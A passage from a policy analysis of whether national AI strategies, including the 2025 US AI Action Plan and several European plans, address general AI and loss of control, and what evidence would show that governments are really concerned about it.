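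A strategy may also omit general AI because nobody thought of it. This is plausible for 2017, when few ministries had AI specialists, but the published text would look the same if officials had discussed general AI and decided to leave it out. Minutes or drafts could distinguish the two cases.

### The American plan of July 2025

The United States provides a later example of a government that discussed general AI but left it out of its plan. The White House published *Winning the Race*, usually called the AI Action Plan, on 23 July 2025. In its introduction, Michael Kratsios (the president's science adviser), David Sacks (the adviser on AI and cryptocurrency) and Marco Rubio (the acting national security adviser) called for "global dominance" in AI and for monitoring "emerging and unforeseen risks". The phrase about risks is too vague to count as a mention, because it could refer to a new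 kind of fraud.

The three main chapters, which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces, don't mention general AI, superintelligence, existential risk or loss of control either. Two passages come fairly close:

- The White House wrote that the inner workings of the most advanced AI systems are "poorly understood", which makes their behaviour hard to predict. It proposed a research programme on interpretability (understanding how a system reaches its outputs), control and robustness. The reason it gave was that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence.
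- It warned that the most powerful systems might soon create new national security risks, such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. These are mainly dangers from people who misuse AI.

Insurance Journal's *Viewpoint* (2025), an opinion article published eight days later, also found that the plan did not address general AI or superintelligence.

American officials knew about the subject. In May 2025 Vice President J.D. Vance told the New York Times that he was worried and had read "AI 2027", a scenario in which companies build superintelligence within a few years. When asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, he said he didn't know and pointed out that China might not pause. Sacks was more dismissive and wrote in August that predictions of a rapid leap to superintelligence had been wrong.

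*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) quotes a 2024 report in which a US congressional advisory commission on China urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire general AI. Ben Buchanan, who had advised Biden on AI, said publicly that the Biden administration took the possibility of general AI seriously and was preparing for it.

Officials emphasized other subjects at the plan's launch. In the White House (2025) press release, Rubio called winning the AI race "non-negotiable", and Sacks wanted to put American workers first and avoid "Orwellian uses" of AI.

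The plan's purpose is the simplest explanation for the omission. Its signatories wrote that it set goals for "near-term execution". *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) likewise describes it as an outline of short- and medium-term steps, and argues that the United States still needs a broader strategy that covers general AI and superintelligence. The disagreement between Vance and Sacks may have been another reason, though there is no direct evidence.

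The plan also shows that a government can do relevant work without mentioning general AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Seven key features of Trump's AI plan* describes investment in interpretability, control and robustness as central to the plan. The White House assigned this research to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, with help from two other bodies. Methods that make a military system predictable might also help people keep control of a much more capable one. A count of mentions would still group this plan with Sweden's.

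The White House also promised a new research and development plan. That would be easier to compare with the research plan of 2019.

### What governments did in 2023 and 2024

If governments that named a danger were really concerned about it, they should have been more likely than others to act on it later. Two actions are easy to check. One is signing the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which 28 countries and the EU recognized that the most advanced AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The other is founding an AI safety institute, a public body that studies the risks of advanced AI, by the end of 2024.

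This table compares strategies with institutes in ten of the 11 countries whose strategies were checked. It leaves out China, whose plan is ambiguous.

| | Founded an institute by the end of 2024 | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| **Named a danger and did not dismiss it** | Britain | Russia |
| **Did not** | Canada, United States | Denmark, Germany, India, Malta, Norway, Sweden |

Of the two governments that named a danger, Britain and Russia, one founded an institute, compared with two of the other eight. The difference between 50% and 25% means very little with so few countries. If three of the ten had been picked at random to found institutes, at least one of Britain and Russia would have been among them 53% of the time.

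Half the countries in each group signed the declaration. In the first group, Britain signed and Russia did not. In the second, Canada, Germany, India and the United States signed and the other four did not. Signing is also a poor test of concern, because Britain hosted the summit and did not invite Russia, and the EU signed as a body, which arguably covers Denmark, Malta and Sweden.

The result for institutes depends heavily on whether the American research plan, which only implies a danger, counts as naming one. If it does, two of the three governments that named a danger founded an institute, compared with one of the other seven. A link at least this strong would arise by chance about 18% of the time.

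Even a perfect match would not show that the concern in a strategy led to the institute. Between the British strategy and the Bletchley summit, Britain changed prime minister twice and ChatGPT made AI a major topic of public discussion. The three countries with institutes also had leading AI companies or researchers, which could explain why their governments acted. Canada's 2017 budget praised Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their research, and in 2023 both warned publicly that AI might cause human extinction.

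It would help to check the strategies of more countries, such as Japan, Singapore and South Korea, which also founded institutes by the end of 2024. But a close study of Britain may reveal more about cause. A memo from early 2023 that cited the 2021 promises to justify the new institute would be better evidence than several more countries in the table.

### Better evidence of concern

Budgets and staff are the easiest evidence to compare, because money and staff devoted to one problem are not available for another. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) reports that Britain's institute began with £100 million and that the government later pledged another £240 million. The institute now has a team that tracks where AI is heading and briefs senior decision makers. The paper estimates that at least 300 people at the institute and its parent ministry work on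 AI policy or on following developments in AI. This is much stronger evidence of concern than the 2021 strategy, but it applies only to the government of 2023 and later.

A good comparison of spending would also separate money for preventing misuse from money for keeping AI under human control. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), South Korea's institute has loss of control in its mandate, while the American centre focuses mainly on cybersecurity and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Both would count as "institutes" in the table above.

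*Interpreting national artificial intelligence plans* (Fatima, Desouza and colleagues, 2022) proposes checking whether a country has the resources to carry out its plan, to distinguish pride and aspiration from real activity. This check can identify promises that a country lacks the resources to keep, but it can't show whether a rich country intends to keep its promises.

A risk register lists the emergencies that a government prepares for, usually with an estimate of how likely and damaging each would be. If officials enter loss of control over AI, they have to compare it with floods and pandemics, which takes more thought than writing that they take it seriously. Planning exercises can serve a similar purpose. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) cites AI scenarios for 2030 that Britain's Government Office for Science published in June 2026 to help policymakers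 plan.

Minutes can show who raised the subject and whether anyone objected. A published summary is less reliable because officials choose what goes into it. Negele and colleagues take the record of an April 2023 Politburo meeting as proof that China's top leaders were considering general AI. The record shows that the leaders wanted to be seen promoting general AI, but not whether they discussed its dangers.

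Successive drafts would be the best evidence of whose concern a single sentence reflects. Several departments probably accepted a warning that appeared in the first draft and survived five rounds of comments, but a warning that an adviser added the night before publication shows little about anyone else's views.

Reviews of what governments carried out help answer this question only if they cover long-term risk. The OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* draws on 2024 surveys and interviews with policymakers. It covers data, infrastructure, research, support for companies, skills and five sectors, such as health and transport. Long-term risk is not one of its headings, so a government could have worked on that risk without the work appearing in the review.

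### Do current European strategies address general AI?

European leaders now refer to general AI more openly, but recent assessments find little preparation for it. In 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said that earlier budget planners had thought AI would approach human reasoning around 2050, and added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year." The Commission's AI Continent Action Plan, from the same year, suggests that the next generation of models could be a leap towards general AI that matches human capabilities.

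Negele and colleagues quote both statements in their report, published in December 2025 and reissued in May 2026, but conclude that EU strategies are not integrated enough to deal with general AI. Responsibility is spread across several parts of the Commission and the member states, which don't work from shared assumptions about how AI will develop. Funding also falls short of the Commission's goals. Only about €7 billion of the €200 billion it hopes to raise for AI is new public money.

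They expect a strategy to cover the economy, defence, safety and international relations together. A government could fall short of this demanding standard and still be worried about losing control of AI. They also concentrate on EU initiatives and do not count how many of the member states' current strategies mention general AI.

*Make AGI preparedness a national priority* (2026), by the German industry association Bitkom, reaches a similar conclusion about Germany. It argues that general AI has barely featured in the country's political debate and that there is no sign of a government plan for it. This is consistent with the government's 2018 strategy, which was limited to "weak" AI. Bitkom welcomes a new government task force on AI as a first step and wants it, or a similar body, to take responsibility for general AI.

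Bitkom's members would benefit from much of what its paper proposes. Five of the paper's six main recommendations are simpler rules for data centres, better conditions for venture capital, easier access to data, public spending on AI and more skilled workers, and the sixth is more AI expertise in government. The paper lists loss of control among the dangers of general AI, but none of the six recommendations is specifically about preventing it.
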